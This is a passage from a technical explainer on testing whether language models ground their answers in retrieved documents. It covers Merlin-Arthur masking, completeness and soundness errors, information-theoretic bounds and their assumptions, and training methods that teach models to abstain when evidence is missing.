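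Masking whole sentences is the better default for testing. Token masking could hide only the word "ten" and leave a clause requiring notice "within … working days of discovery". The gap shows that a number is missing, which makes abstaining easier than after a failed retrieval, where the whole clause is absent.

The tester must also choose between masking attention and editing the text. Attention masking leaves no placeholder for the model to recognise and keeps every remaining word in its original position. Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues compared it with replacing the hidden text by "..." and found similar results. Editing the text, however, works on models that a tester can reach only through an online service, and it lets a person read exactly what the model received. Plain deletion also looks more like a real retrieval failure. The main risk of editing is a dangling reference, such as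 "this period" when the edit has removed the period it refers to.

With an online service, the tester may not be able to rank the text either, because AtMan requires access to the model's attention. If the service returns probabilities for a given answer, the tester can get a similar ranking by deleting one sentence at a time and comparing how much the probability changes. Otherwise, the tester can use another model's ranking or delete the sentences that annotators have marked as evidence. A shared set of stripped contexts is useful for comparing models even when AtMan is available, because AtMan produces a different test for each model.

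### Checking that the evidence is gone

AtMan shows which text a model depends on, which may not be the text that supports the answer. Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues therefore also measure groundedness, or how much of the gold evidence (the text marked in the benchmark as supporting the answer) remains in each version. Groundedness should be high for Merlin and low for Morgana. On SQuAD, they check for the marked answer, and on HotpotQA, for the sentences that annotators listed as supporting facts. TriviaQA has no such marks, so they search the remaining text for the answer.

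Groundedness changes how to interpret a correct answer:

| Correct answer on | Gold evidence survives | Gold evidence is gone |
|---|---|---|
| The helpful version (Merlin) | The model probably read it | Memory, a guess or an irrelevant cue |
| The stripped version (Morgana) | Morgana failed to remove it | Memory, a guess or evidence that nobody marked |

The top right cell matters because Merlin selects only for text that makes the right answer likely. If a model has learned to answer from an irrelevant cue, Merlin may keep the cue and hide the evidence. Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues found that standard fine-tuning raised completeness in this way while lowering groundedness. High completeness with low groundedness may therefore indicate that a model is answering from irrelevant cues.

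Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues say that the case in the bottom left cell becomes more common late in training, as the model grows harder to mislead. Dropping these questions would bias the sample. As the five-clause example showed, Morgana's rule can leave the evidence in place because the model would have abstained without it. It is better to hide the surviving evidence too and run the model again.

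The check is reliable only if the supporting sentences are marked correctly. Annotators may overlook a second sentence that supports the same answer, and a text search can find the word "Paris" in a sentence unrelated to the question. For yes-or-no questions, a text search finds the answer almost anywhere or nowhere. A company's own archive has no marks, so somebody has to read a sample of the stripped contexts, perhaps with the help of a model that rates whether each one still contains enough to answer the question.

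### Deciding what the model answered

Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues score by exact match, which takes little compute and is repeatable but penalises correct answers that are worded differently. For example, "not in time" is a correct reply to the contract question, but it doesn't match "too late". Giving this reply on the unaltered context removes the question from the test, and giving it on the helpful version counts as a completeness error. On the stripped version, "the contract sets no deadline" would count as a soundness error if the scorer accepted only "Reject" as an abstention.

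A judge model is a second language model that labels each output as correct, wrong or an abstention. It can handle different wordings, but its mistakes limit how small an error the test can detect. If a model abstains on every stripped context and the judge mistakes 5% of these abstentions for answers, the measured soundness error is 5% rather than zero. A tester should label a sample by hand to measure the judge's error rate, separately for answers and abstentions.

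Wording also affects the choice of what to hide, because Morgana's score treats every output except the reference answer and "Reject" as wrong, including correct paraphrases. The problem is much worse for long answers. If the model gives each token of a 20-token answer a probability of 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of only about 1%, and the score counts the other 99% as error even if most of it is good paraphrases. The method works best when the answer is a name, a number or a short verdict.

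Teacher forcing, which Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues use to measure accuracy, can also mislead. The tester feeds the model the reference answer one token at a time and checks its prediction of each next token. In normal use, the model continues from its own words. Suppose the reference is "No, too late" and the model would have started with "Yes". Teacher forcing replaces the "Yes" with "No", after which "too late" is easy to predict. A score that averages over tokens would then rate the answer as mostly right, although the buyer would have received the wrong answer.

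Teacher forcing and free generation give the same result if the deployed system always outputs its top prediction and the scorer counts a match only when every token of the reference, including the end marker, is the model's top prediction. The results can differ if the system samples its words at random or reasons in writing before it answers. Teacher forcing is convenient for ranking sentences because it gives the probability of a particular answer directly. For the final scores, the tester should let the model write freely, with the same settings as in deployment.

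### Reporting the two errors

In an invented example, a model answers 400 of 500 test questions correctly from their unaltered contexts. On the helpful versions of these 400, it gives 380 correct answers, 12 wrong answers and 8 abstentions, so the completeness error is 20/400, or 5%. The first column below shows its outputs on the stripped versions. The tester then finds that the gold evidence survived in 50 of them, hides it and reruns those 50, which gives the second column.

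| Stripped versions | First run | Surviving evidence hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 18 |
| Wrong answers | 100 | 106 |
| Abstentions | 240 | 276 |
| Loose soundness error | 25% | 26.5% |
| Strict soundness error | 40% | 31% |

The surviving evidence had made the model look slightly too good under the loose definition and much too bad under the strict one. The model got most of its correct answers in the first run by reading rather than from memory. After the repair, the two definitions differ by 4.5 percentage points, so the choice between them matters less.

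Each rate also needs a margin of error. With 400 questions, the 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method) is 3.3–7.6% for the completeness error and 26.7–35.7% for the repaired strict soundness error. The case file in the planning-law test leaves 22 questions open, and two errors on those give an interval of about 3–28%. Zero errors in 400 questions are still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.75%. Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues do not give the number of questions behind each figure in their main results table, so readers cannot tell whether a difference of two or three points between models is more than chance.

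## Turning two error rates into a guaranteed bound

The model in the last example had a completeness error of 5% and a strict soundness error of 31%. A theorem by Wäldchen and colleagues converts two such error rates into a lower bound, in bits, on the information about the correct answer in the evidence that Merlin keeps. They proved it for classifiers with two classes, so it is easiest to follow with a question that has two possible answers.

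Suppose an archive holds 200 supplier contracts, and a tester asks for each one whether a notice given fifteen working days after discovery is in time. The answer is yes for 100 contracts and no for the other 100. Merlin selects a few clauses from each contract, and the model answers "yes", "no" or "Reject" from those clauses alone.

### Precision, entropy and information

The precision of the clauses Merlin selects from a contract is the share of all contracts containing those clauses that have the same answer as the original contract. If every contract with a ten-day deadline has the answer "no", selecting that clause gives a precision of 100%. The written-form clause is equally common in contracts with either answer, so selecting it gives a precision of 50%. Average precision is the mean over all the contracts.

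Binary entropy measures the uncertainty about a two-way outcome with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*:

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

Entropy is 1 bit when *p* is one half and 0 when the outcome is certain. Mutual information is the amount by which seeing the clauses reduces the entropy of the answer. In this archive, the answer starts with an entropy of 1 bit. The ten-day clause removes all of it, so it carries 1 bit of information about the answer, while the written-form clause removes none and carries 0 bits.

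If the classes are balanced, the average information is at least 1 − *H*(average precision). It can be higher because precision may vary between selections. Suppose half of the selections have a precision of 100% and half have 60%. The average information is then 0.51 bits, but the bound from the average precision of 80% is only 0.28 bits.

Testers can rarely measure precision directly. As Wäldchen and colleagues point out, a selection large enough to indicate the class will probably not appear twice in the same dataset. Their theorem instead gives a minimum precision based on the completeness and soundness errors.

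### From the errors to the bound

Let *c* be the completeness error and *s* the soundness error, and suppose both are 10%. The model correctly answers "no" from Merlin's clauses for at least 90 of the 100 "no" contracts. We call a selection of clauses convincing if it leads the model to answer "no". If a "yes" contract contains a convincing selection, Morgana can leave only those clauses visible, and the model will wrongly answer "no". If Morgana always finds a convincing selection when one exists, a soundness error of 10% means that at most 10 of the 100 "yes" contracts contain one.

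Convincing selections therefore occur in at least 90 "no" contracts and at most 10 "yes" contracts. Of the contracts that contain one, at most 10 in 100 have the other answer. Merlin also fails on up to 10% of the contracts, and the theorem counts each failure as a total loss of precision. Adding the two gives an effective error of 20%. In general:

*e* = *c* + *s* / (1 − *c* + *s*)

Average precision is at least 1 − *e*, so the certified information is 1 − *H*(*e*) bits, as long as *e* is no more than one half. (This argument treats a convincing set of clauses as one item. The theorem needs a further condition to cover many different selections, which comes up below.)

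*c* and *s* are each the error rate in whichever class is worse. A model with no completeness errors on the "no" contracts and 20% on the "yes" contracts has a *c* of 20%, although the average over the two classes is 10%.

| Completeness error, *c* | Soundness error, *s* | Effective error, *e* | Certified information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 1 bit |
| 0% | 5% | 4.8% | 0.72 bits |
| 0% | 20% | 16.7% | 0.35 bits |
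| 0% | 50% | 33.3% | 0.08 bits |
| 0% | 100% | 50% | 0 bits |
| 10% | 10% | 20% | 0.28 bits |
| 20% | 0% | 20% | 0.28 bits |
| 5% | 31% | 29.6% | 0.12 bits |

The fifth row describes a model that is always right when it has the evidence and always wrong when it does not. Its completeness is perfect, but the bound is zero because the text that leads the model to one answer may be just as common in documents with the other answer.

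The bound falls quickly as the effective error rises. An error of 1% lowers it by 0.08 bits, 5% by 0.29 bits and 11% by half a bit. Parcalabescu explains that rare errors reduce the bound so much because nobody can predict which answers they will affect.

### Why soundness is usually the limiting error

When both errors are near zero, the divisor 1 − *c* + *s* is close to 1, so *e* is roughly *c* + *s* and the two errors count equally. When they are larger, the completeness error counts slightly more. A completeness error of 20% alone leaves 0.28 bits, while a soundness error of 20% alone leaves 0.35.

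If soundness limits the bound in practice, it is because training tends to reduce the completeness error but leave the soundness error high. For example, a fine-tuned model with a completeness error of 2% and a soundness error of 60% would have 0.03 bits of certified information. Eliminating the completeness error would raise this only to 0.05 bits, but cutting the soundness error to 10% would raise it to 0.49 bits.

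### When the bound is empty

Binary entropy is symmetric around 50%, so 1 − *H*(*e*) rises again once *e* exceeds 50%, but this rise does not mean more information is guaranteed. If *e* is 70%, the theorem guarantees only a precision of at least 30%, which allows a precision of 50% and therefore no information. So the certified information must be set to zero whenever *e* is above 50%.

A model that always abstains is a good test case for code that implements the formula. Its completeness error is 100% and its soundness error is 0%, so the fraction in the formula becomes 0/0. A model that answers only one question in 100, and gets it right, has an *e* of 99%, and without the cut-off the formula would give it 0.92 bits. If such a model also has a soundness error of 1%, *e* reaches 149%, for which entropy isn't defined. Capping *e* at one half fixes these last two cases, but the code needs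 to handle 0/0 separately.

This check is still needed under conditional evaluation, which tests only the questions a model answers correctly from the unaltered contexts. A model that always abstains has no such questions to test. But a model could answer well from full contexts and abstain whenever any text is missing, and its conditional errors would also be 100% and 0%.

### From two classes to open-ended answers

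Most questions have more than two possible answers. Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues handle this by counting the reference answer as correct and every other output as incorrect. They treat this two-way outcome as one bit of information.

This changes what a class is. In the archive, each contract belongs to a class, and the proof counts how many "yes" contracts contain text that convinces the model of "no". Open-ended questions each have their own reference answer, and no document belongs to the class "incorrect", so the proof has no documents to count in that class. The theorem does not cover the reduction, although Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues state that the reduction preserves the guarantees. Wäldchen and colleagues restrict their theory to two classes and leave the extension to future work.

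The value of one bit is also an assumption, and it holds only when the answer is equally likely to be correct or incorrect. Suppose the question is which of 1,000 equally likely suppliers signed a contract. The answer carries about 10 bits, but learning whether a random guess was correct gives only about 0.01 bits, because the guess was almost certainly wrong.

The formula can also give a high bound when a model answers from memory. In the theorem, *s* counts only wrong answers, which is the loose definition of soundness. A model that has memorised the answer to every test question and ignores the documents is right on both Merlin's and Morgana's contexts. Both errors are then zero and the formula gives a full bit, although the documents contributed nothing. The theorem still holds because it concerns everything the model receives, including the question. If each question appears only once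 in the test, the question alone can identify the answer.

Strict soundness fixes this case. The model never abstains, so its strict soundness error is 100% and its bound is zero. Since *e* never falls when *s* rises, the strict bound is never higher than the loose one. The model from the last section has a loose soundness error of 26.5% and a strict one of 31%, which give bounds of 0.16 and 0.12 bits.

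A tester can closely match the theorem's setting by asking the same yes-or-no question about many documents, with the answers split evenly between yes and no, as in the archive. For open-ended questions, the result is better treated as a score modelled on the theorem than as a strict guarantee. A high score still requires both error rates to be low.

### The Explained Information Fraction

A model that often answers incorrectly also has a low bound, which makes it hard to tell weak grounding from weak ability. Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues therefore introduced the Explained Information Fraction (EIF), which divides the certified information by the information that the model's predictions carry about the correct answer. For a balanced two-way task with the same error rate in both classes, the divisor is 1 − *H*(accuracy).

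With errors of 10% each and an accuracy of 90%, the EIF is 0.28/0.53, or 0.52. The divisor shrinks as accuracy falls, reaching zero at 50%. With the same two errors and 70% accuracy, the divisor is 0.12 and the EIF is 2.3, which makes no sense as a share.

Conditional evaluation solves this by keeping only the questions the model answers correctly. Accuracy on those questions is 100%, so the divisor is one bit and the EIF equals the certified information. Like conditional completeness, the score means little unless the model's accuracy is reported with it.

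### Three quantities set to one

The short formula for *e* is a special case. The full theorem has three more quantities:

*e* = *c* + (*κ*/*α*)*s* / (1 − *c* + (*κ*/*α*)(*s*/*B*))

*B* is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller. *κ* measures how unevenly the selected text is spread between the classes, and *α* measures Morgana's strength relative to Merlin's. Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues set all three to about 1, which they justify by argument rather than measurement.

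Class balance is the easiest to arrange, because a tester can choose equal numbers of questions from each class. It matters because an unbalanced answer has less than one bit of entropy. If 90% of the contracts had the answer "no", the entropy would be only 0.47 bits. Error rates of 10% each, which guarantee 0.28 bits in a balanced test, would then guarantee nothing. Conditional evaluation can upset the balance. If the model answers 95 of the "no" contracts and 60 of the "yes" contracts correctly, the remaining test set is uneven, although its entropy falls only to 0.96 bits.

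The quantity *κ*, which Wäldchen and colleagues call asymmetric feature correlation, is harder to control. They illustrate it with an invented set of 14 pictures. Class A has six pictures that each show a different fish, and one that shows six different fruits. Class B has six pictures that each show one of those fruits, and one that shows all six fish. Merlin selects a fish for class A and a fruit for class B, and the classifier learns to answer A when it sees a fish and B when it sees a fruit.

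The code fails only on the two crowded pictures, so both error rates are 1/7. But each fish and each fruit appears once in each class, so every selection has a precision of 50% and carries no information. With *κ* set to 1, the formula still gives 0.14 bits. The true value of *κ* is 6, which raises *e* to 64%, and the bound then correctly guarantees no information. With 100 fish and 100 fruits instead of six of each, the uncorrected formula would give 0.86 bits, although the selections would still carry no information.

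A similar case could arise in an archive where 100 contracts each have a differently worded short deadline, and one master agreement quotes all 100 clauses in an annex before replacing them with a longer deadline. Each clause then appears once with the answer "no" and once with the answer "yes". Morgana can exploit this in only one document, the master agreement, so the soundness error stays low.

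Wäldchen and colleagues say they cannot currently confirm whether a real dataset has a low *κ*. They expect this to matter little in practice, because Merlin and the classifier would have to learn a code that also works on new data, and they conjecture that such codes are hard to find. Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues argue that strongly uneven data is unlikely when the task is to extract answers from documents, and that developers could filter out conflicting text beforehand.

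A separate theorem in the 2022 paper avoids *κ* by making a weaker claim. If Morgana is perfect, the theorem guarantees that the selections completely determine the class on some large part of the data. In the fish example, this part is the 12 uncrowded pictures. The tester learns that such a part exists and how large it is, but not that the selections are informative across the whole dataset.

Some experimental evidence supports the simplified formula. Wäldchen and colleagues tested it on pairs of handwritten digits, where small selections recur often enough to measure their precision. The bound was always below the measured precision. It was close for large selections and much too low for very small ones, partly because the classifier tended to stop identifying one of the two digits.

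In another experiment, Wäldchen and colleagues trained a classifier on census data to accept only men and penalised Merlin for revealing the entry for sex. Without a soundness requirement, Merlin signalled a person's sex by selecting "education" for men and "hours per week" for women. Once they required soundness of at least 90%, this code stopped working. Merlin then revealed the entry despite the penalty, and when they raised the penalty, accuracy fell to 45%, about chance. The theorem predicts this behaviour, but both tests used small classifiers, and they call for more extensive tests on other datasets.

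### Does a weak Morgana make the bound too low?

The proof relies on Morgana finding the text that would mislead the model, so Morgana's strength matters. Parcalabescu claims that a weak Morgana "does not make the number wrong, only pessimistic", because anything it fails to find leaves the bound lower than necessary. But the theorem implies that missed attacks leave the bound too high.

Suppose the completeness error is zero and 20 of the 100 "yes" contracts contain text that would lead the model to answer "no". If Morgana finds all 20, the measured soundness error is 20% and the bound is 0.35 bits. If a weaker Morgana finds only 5, the measured error is 5% and the bound rises to 0.72 bits, even though the model is no better grounded.

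The strength ratio *α* is supposed to correct for this. It is the rate at which Morgana misleads the model on documents from the wrong class, divided by the rate at which Merlin convinces it on documents from the right class, counting only documents that contain one of Merlin's convincing selections. Here Morgana succeeds on a quarter of its documents and Merlin on all of his, so *α* is 0.25. Dividing the measured 5% by 0.25 gives 20% again and restores the bound of 0.35. A later lemma in the same paper multiplies by *α* instead, but the proof of the theorem divides by it. Setting *α* to 1 removes the correction. If Morgana finds nothing, both *s* and *α* are zero and the theorem gives no bound, but the short formula still gives a full bit.

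Parcalabescu's claim does hold for some other weaknesses:

- **Merlin is weak.** Poor selections raise the completeness error and lower the bound. Wäldchen and colleagues saw this with digits, where the bound was pessimistic when Merlin had to learn his selections from the training set while Morgana could optimise directly on the test pictures.
- **Morgana leaves the evidence in place, and the tester uses strict soundness.** In the last section's example, surviving evidence raised the strict error from 31% to 40%, which lowers the bound from 0.12 to 0.07 bits. Under loose soundness the same lapse raises the bound from 0.16 to 0.18.

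But if Morgana hides the evidence and misses the combination of remaining clauses that would have misled the model, the bound is too high under either definition. A developer who wants a good score therefore has an incentive to use a weak Morgana. Wäldchen and colleagues make a related point about audits of hiring software, where the result depends on whether the auditor's Morgana has as much computing power as the company's Merlin.

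Using the same method for both procedures, as Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues do with AtMan, is a sensible precaution, but it does not guarantee equal success, because one task can be harder than the other. If a contract states the deadline twice, Merlin succeeds by keeping either copy, but Morgana has to hide both. Wäldchen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which Merlin shows a few pixels that add up to a certain number. To mislead the classifier, Morgana would have to find pixels with the same sum in a much fuller picture, a problem with no known efficient solution. The classifier makes no measured errors, even though the pixels Merlin shows for one of the classes carry no information.

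We can also estimate how much Morgana misses by comparing the AtMan shortcut with a full search on short contexts. If the full search causes soundness errors on 30 of 100 contexts and the shortcut causes them on 24, the shortcut finds 80% of them. Dividing the strict error of 31% by 0.8 gives 39%, which lowers the bound from 0.12 to 0.08 bits. This correction is rough because the shortcut may miss a larger share of errors in long documents, where there are many more combinations to search.

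### Allowing for a finite test

The theorem assumes the true error rates, but a tester has only estimates from a sample. For the 400 test questions in the example, the upper limits of the 95% intervals are 7.6% for completeness error and 35.7% for strict soundness error. Putting these limits into the formula lowers the bound from 0.12 to 0.06 bits, and the lower figure is more defensible as a guarantee.

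Wäldchen and colleagues give a more cautious correction that adds the same margin to both errors. For *N* test questions in each class and a permitted failure probability of *η*, the margin is the square root of ln(4/*η*)/(2*N*). With 400 questions in each class and *η* at 5%, this is 7.4 percentage points, which would reduce the guaranteed bound in the example to only about 0.01 bits. They add a further term for any difference between the test data and the data the system is used on. The size of that term for a company's archive cannot be measured with a benchmark.

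### What the bound certifies

If its assumptions hold, the bound guarantees that the text Merlin selects carries at least a certain number of bits of information about the correct answer, on average over data like the test data. Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues describe it as a bound on the information between the context and the generated answer, which is a close but not identical quantity. The two are nearly equal when the completeness error is low, because the model's answers on Merlin's contexts then almost always match the reference.

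An average cannot apply to a single answer, although Parcalabescu writes that such a number "applies to a single answer after the fact". Wäldchen and colleagues show that if the average precision is at least 95%, then at least 80% of the individual selections have a precision of 75% or more. If the average is only known to be at least 80%, as when both error rates are 10%, the same calculation guarantees that precision for at least 20% of the selections. The calculation does not identify which selections these are in either case.

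An EIF of 0.5 corresponds to an effective error of 11%. It does not mean that half of the answers came from the documents. A high score also does not guarantee that an answer is true, because all of these calculations treat the test set's reference answer as correct.

### How conformal prediction differs

Someone deciding whether to trust a particular answer needs a different kind of guarantee. Conformal prediction provides one by calibrating a decision rule on examples with known labels. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) applies it to hallucination detectors. Their raw scores are hard to interpret because the same threshold might catch 90% of hallucinations in one dataset and 60% in another.

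*CiteGuard* uses the approach to decide which sentences of an answer to keep. It scores how well the retrieved evidence supports each claim and converts the score into a p-value, the probability that an unsupported claim would score at least as well. A standard statistical procedure then selects claims so that the expected share of unsupported ones among those kept stays below a limit the user chooses. On the benchmarks FEVER and Natural Questions, with the limit at 10%, the share of unsupported claims fell from 28–31% to below 10%, and the system kept 86–92% of the supported claims.

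This guarantee accounts for the finite size of the calibration set and needs no adversary, so there is no *κ* or *α* to estimate. It assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration examples and the new ones could be shuffled together without changing their statistical properties. A new model or a different archive can break that assumption. The guarantee also holds only on average, so any particular sentence the system keeps may still be unsupported.

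Conformal filtering checks whether the documents support a claim, not whether the model relied on them. If a model remembers the ten-day deadline from training and the clause that states it happens to be in the context, the claim still passes.

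## Training data and losses in which abstaining is sometimes right

To raise the bound, a developer usually has to lower the soundness error, which requires training examples where abstaining is correct. These examples must closely resemble answerable ones, or the model can abstain on them without checking the evidence.

### Questions written to look answerable

For *Know What You Don't Know* (2018), Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang built SQuAD 2.0 by adding 53,775 unanswerable questions to an existing set of answerable ones about Wikipedia paragraphs. They paid crowdworkers to write the new questions about the same paragraphs.

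Each unanswerable question had to refer to something in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The paragraph doesn't answer "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", but the Act looks like an answer. These rules stop a model from spotting unanswerable questions by their unrelated vocabulary, or by the absence of any name or date of the right kind. About half of the wrong answers that people and models gave to unanswerable questions exactly matched the plausible ones.

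Unanswerable questions make up 33% of the training set, 50% of the development set and 49% of the test set.

Rajpurkar and colleagues also tried two automatic methods. One paired questions with other paragraphs from the same article, and the other swapped names, numbers or adjectives in answerable questions. They trained and tested three models on each kind of data. The best F1 scores were 83.0 and 89.6 on the automatic versions but only 67.6 on SQuAD 2.0. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words and, in this case, full credit for a correct abstention. The models are from 2018, so the scores are only useful for comparing the datasets.

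Some questions that people write to be unanswerable do have answers. The researchers found 7 such questions among the 100 they inspected. At that rate, about 3,000 training questions would wrongly train the model to abstain.

The crowdworkers also changed the question and left the context alone. Half of the inspected questions used a negation, an antonym or a swapped name, number or date, such as asking about the fourth assessment report when the paragraph covers the third. These questions are good practice in close reading, but when retrieval fails, the question is ordinary and the context is missing a clause. A model might also learn to abstain whenever a question contains words like "never".

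Each question cost about 25 cents to write, at five questions per paragraph, seven minutes per paragraph and $10.50 an hour. A company that needs lawyers to write questions about its contracts would pay far more.

### Distillation on SQuAD 2.0

A model can also learn from another model's probabilities instead of a fixed reference answer. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes a response, and a stronger teacher model gives its probabilities for the next token at each position in the response. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

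*Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces cOPD, a method that adds a second teacher weaker than the student. cOPD raises a token's probability if the strong teacher rates it higher than the student does and the weak teacher rates it lower. It lowers the probability in the reverse case and ignores all other tokens. If the strong teacher tends to abstain where the weak one guesses, cOPD should favour abstention.

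They trained two students on SQuAD 2.0, using only questions that the weak teacher got wrong in all eight attempts and the strong teacher got right at least once. This left 8,080 questions (27% unanswerable) for the Qwen student and 16,359 (50% unanswerable) for the Llama student. They tested both students on the full development set.

| | Qwen3-1.7B, exact match | Qwen3-1.7B, correct abstentions | Llama-3.2-3B, exact match | Llama-3.2-3B, correct abstentions |
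|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 60.1% | 55.7% | 54.2% | 46.2% |
| Strong teacher | 68.4% | 62.3% | 67.1% | 69.5% |
| Best single-teacher distillation | 71.4% | 69.9% | 67.4% | 70.6% |
| cOPD | 72.1% | 71.6% | 69.0% | 73.0% |

Exact match covers both answerable and unanswerable questions. If a correct abstention counts as a match, the figures imply that cOPD also raised exact match on answerable questions, from about 65% to 73% for Qwen and from 62% to 65% for Llama. The students therefore did not gain soundness by abstaining more often on answerable and unanswerable questions alike.

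Most of the improvement came from ordinary distillation with one teacher, and the weak teacher added only two or three points to the abstention rate. After training, both students still failed to abstain on more than a quarter of the unanswerable questions, although some of those are probably mislabeled.

### Contexts cut at successive points

Regime Boundary Alignment changes the context rather than the question, but the model trained with it still answered most questions when only part of the evidence remained. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (Sato, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) proposes Evidence Sufficiency Boundary Training (ESBT), which includes examples with partial evidence in the training set.

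Each question comes with four contexts. For the contract question, they could be:

1. **Unsupported:** the delivery clause. The target is abstention.
2. **Partial:** the written-form clause, which is on the topic but sets no deadline. The target is abstention.
3. **Just sufficient:** the ten-day clause. The target is "too late".
4. **Redundant:** the ten-day clause and the clause on repairs. The target is still "too late".

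The loss includes the usual term for the correct output in each context. It also compares the log-probability of the start of the answer with that of the abstention. In the partial context, it adds a penalty unless the first minus the second is below −*m*. In the just-sufficient context, it adds one unless this difference is above *m*. With natural logarithms and an *m* of 1, avoiding the penalty requires the abstention to be at least 2.7 times as probable as the start of the answer in the partial context, and the reverse in the just-sufficient context. Other terms discourage the model from losing confidence when redundant text appears and from refusing ordinary answerable questions.

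The training set had 2,400 questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, and the model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. "Correct switch" is the share of questions on which the model first preferred the answer at the just-sufficient context.

| Training | Unsupported answers on unanswerable questions | Needless refusals | F1 on answerable questions | Correct switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 77.8% | 0% | 66.0 | 0% |
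| Question-level refusal | 16.3% | 24.7% | 54.4 | 41.2% |
| Token-level abstention | 10.1% | 23.6% | 59.0 | 78.1% |
| ESBT | 9.5% | 23.4% | 58.4 | 80.7% |

The token-level method used the same four contexts without the extra boundary terms and performed almost as well as ESBT. The contexts therefore seem to account for most of the improvement, although the token-level method also generated its answers differently. ESBT's small advantage was measured with only one model and one training seed, so it may be due to chance.

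All three methods that taught abstention refused almost a quarter of the answerable questions, which is a serious drawback for many applications. ESBT also gave unsupported answers to 18.0% of the unanswerable 2WikiMultiHopQA questions, compared with 5.6% on HotpotQA and 4.2% on MuSiQue. Sato and colleagues attribute this to contexts that mention the right people or things but lack the fact connecting them, a problem similar to the one in the contract case.

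The contexts are cheap to build only where annotators have already marked the supporting passages, which is rarely the case in a company's archive.

### Sorting questions by what the model knows

ERA (Evidence-based Reliability Alignment), the method of Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026) in *ERA*, also takes account of the model's memory. The researchers ask the model each question several times without documents, and treat the answer as known if the model is right often enough. GPT-4o then judges whether the retrieved passages contain the answer. This gives four groups, each with a preferred response:

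| | Documents contain the answer | Documents do not contain the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Model knows the answer** | The correct answer | The correct answer, from memory |
| **Model does not know it** | The correct answer | "I don't know" |

DPO then trains the model to prefer these responses to the alternatives. When neither source contains the answer, even the correct answer counts as a rejected alternative, so training does not reward a lucky guess.

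Strict soundness counts an answer from memory as an error, so it conflicts with the target in the top right cell. A developer could change that target to abstention, but the sorting would then depend only on the documents, so there would be no reason to test the model's memory. ERA suits a general assistant better than a system that should answer only from an archive.

ERA also gives more weight to training examples with a high conflict score. Two components added to the model predict which group a question belongs to, one from the question alone and the other from the question and the documents. The score is high when one predicts support for an answer and the other predicts none. Shin and colleagues describe this as a conflict between memory and retrieved evidence. However, they define "supported" as the two groups where the documents contain the answer, whether or not the model knows it.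 The score therefore compares two predictions about whether the documents contain the answer, one of them made without seeing the documents.

On Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions, ERA scored higher overall than Divide-Then-Align (DTA), the earlier method that sorts examples in the same way. The overall score, which combines the quality of answers and abstentions, was 0.465 with DTA and 0.545 with ERA for Qwen3-8B, and 0.524 with DTA and 0.604 with ERA for Llama-3.1-8B.

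The improvement did not always come from abstaining more. With Qwen, ERA abstained on 40.8% of the questions that neither source could answer, compared with 47.6% for DTA. When only the model's memory held the answer, ERA answered 60.6% of the questions correctly, and it counts these answers as successes.

### Contexts stripped against the current model

Merlin-Arthur training needs only questions with contexts and reference answers, and it creates the unanswerable examples during training. In the setup of Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, each step works as follows:

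1. Take a batch of questions with their contexts and reference answers.
2. Build Merlin's and Morgana's versions of each context as in testing, by running AtMan on the current model.
3. Run the model on the original context and both altered versions, without indicating which is which, and compute a loss for each.
4. Combine the three losses and update the model.
5. Repeat with a new batch, using the updated model to choose what to hide.

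The combined loss is

loss = 0.25 × *L*(original) + 0.5 × *L*(Merlin) + 0.25 × *L*(Morgana)

The original context and Merlin's version both use the standard fine-tuning loss. The researchers chose the weights after small trials. A weight of 1 on the original context and 0 on the others gives standard fine-tuning, which they use as their baseline.

Merlin's version keeps the model from learning to abstain whenever text is missing, which it could do if every altered context called for abstention. Merlin and Morgana both hide 60% of the sentences, so the model has to base its decision on the sentences that remain.

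Rebuilding the contexts helps when the model finds a new shortcut. Suppose it learns to abstain on the contract question whenever the context mentions no period of days. Morgana can then keep the thirty-day repair period in the context. A model that applies this period to the notice will answer wrongly, so it has to learn which period governs the notice. Parcalabescu argues that a fixed dataset can cover only the mistakes the model was making when it was created.

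In the published setup, the altered contexts may lag slightly behind the model because each of 64 GPUs builds them for eight questions before the updates. If the questions are all different, that makes 512, enough for four batches of 128. Rebuilding the contexts is not always necessary, since Regime Boundary Alignment eliminated unsupported answers on its main test with contexts fixed in advance. Rebuilding should help most when the useful shortcuts are hard to predict.

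### The averaged loss on Morgana's contexts

In the January 2026 version of the paper, the loss on Morgana's context averages the losses for two targets, the correct answer and "Reject":

*L*(Morgana) = −½ log₂ *p*(correct) − ½ log₂ *p*(reject)

The probabilities *p*(correct) and *p*(reject) cannot add up to more than 1, so their product is largest when each is one half, which gives the minimum loss of 1 bit. If either output were accepted, the loss would instead be −log₂ [*p*(correct) + *p*(reject)], which is zero whenever the two probabilities add up to 1.

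The table compares these losses with one whose only target is "Reject", for four possible models. All losses are in bits.

| Correct answer | "Reject" | Wrong answers | Averaged loss | Loss that accepts either | "Reject" only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 98% | 1% | 3.34 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 98% | 1% | 1% | 3.34 | 0.01 | 6.64 |
| 20% | 20% | 60% | 2.32 | 1.32 | 2.32 |

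The averaged loss is lower for a model that gives wrong answers 60% of the time than for one that abstains 98% of the time. This loss penalises confident abstention even when all the evidence is missing.

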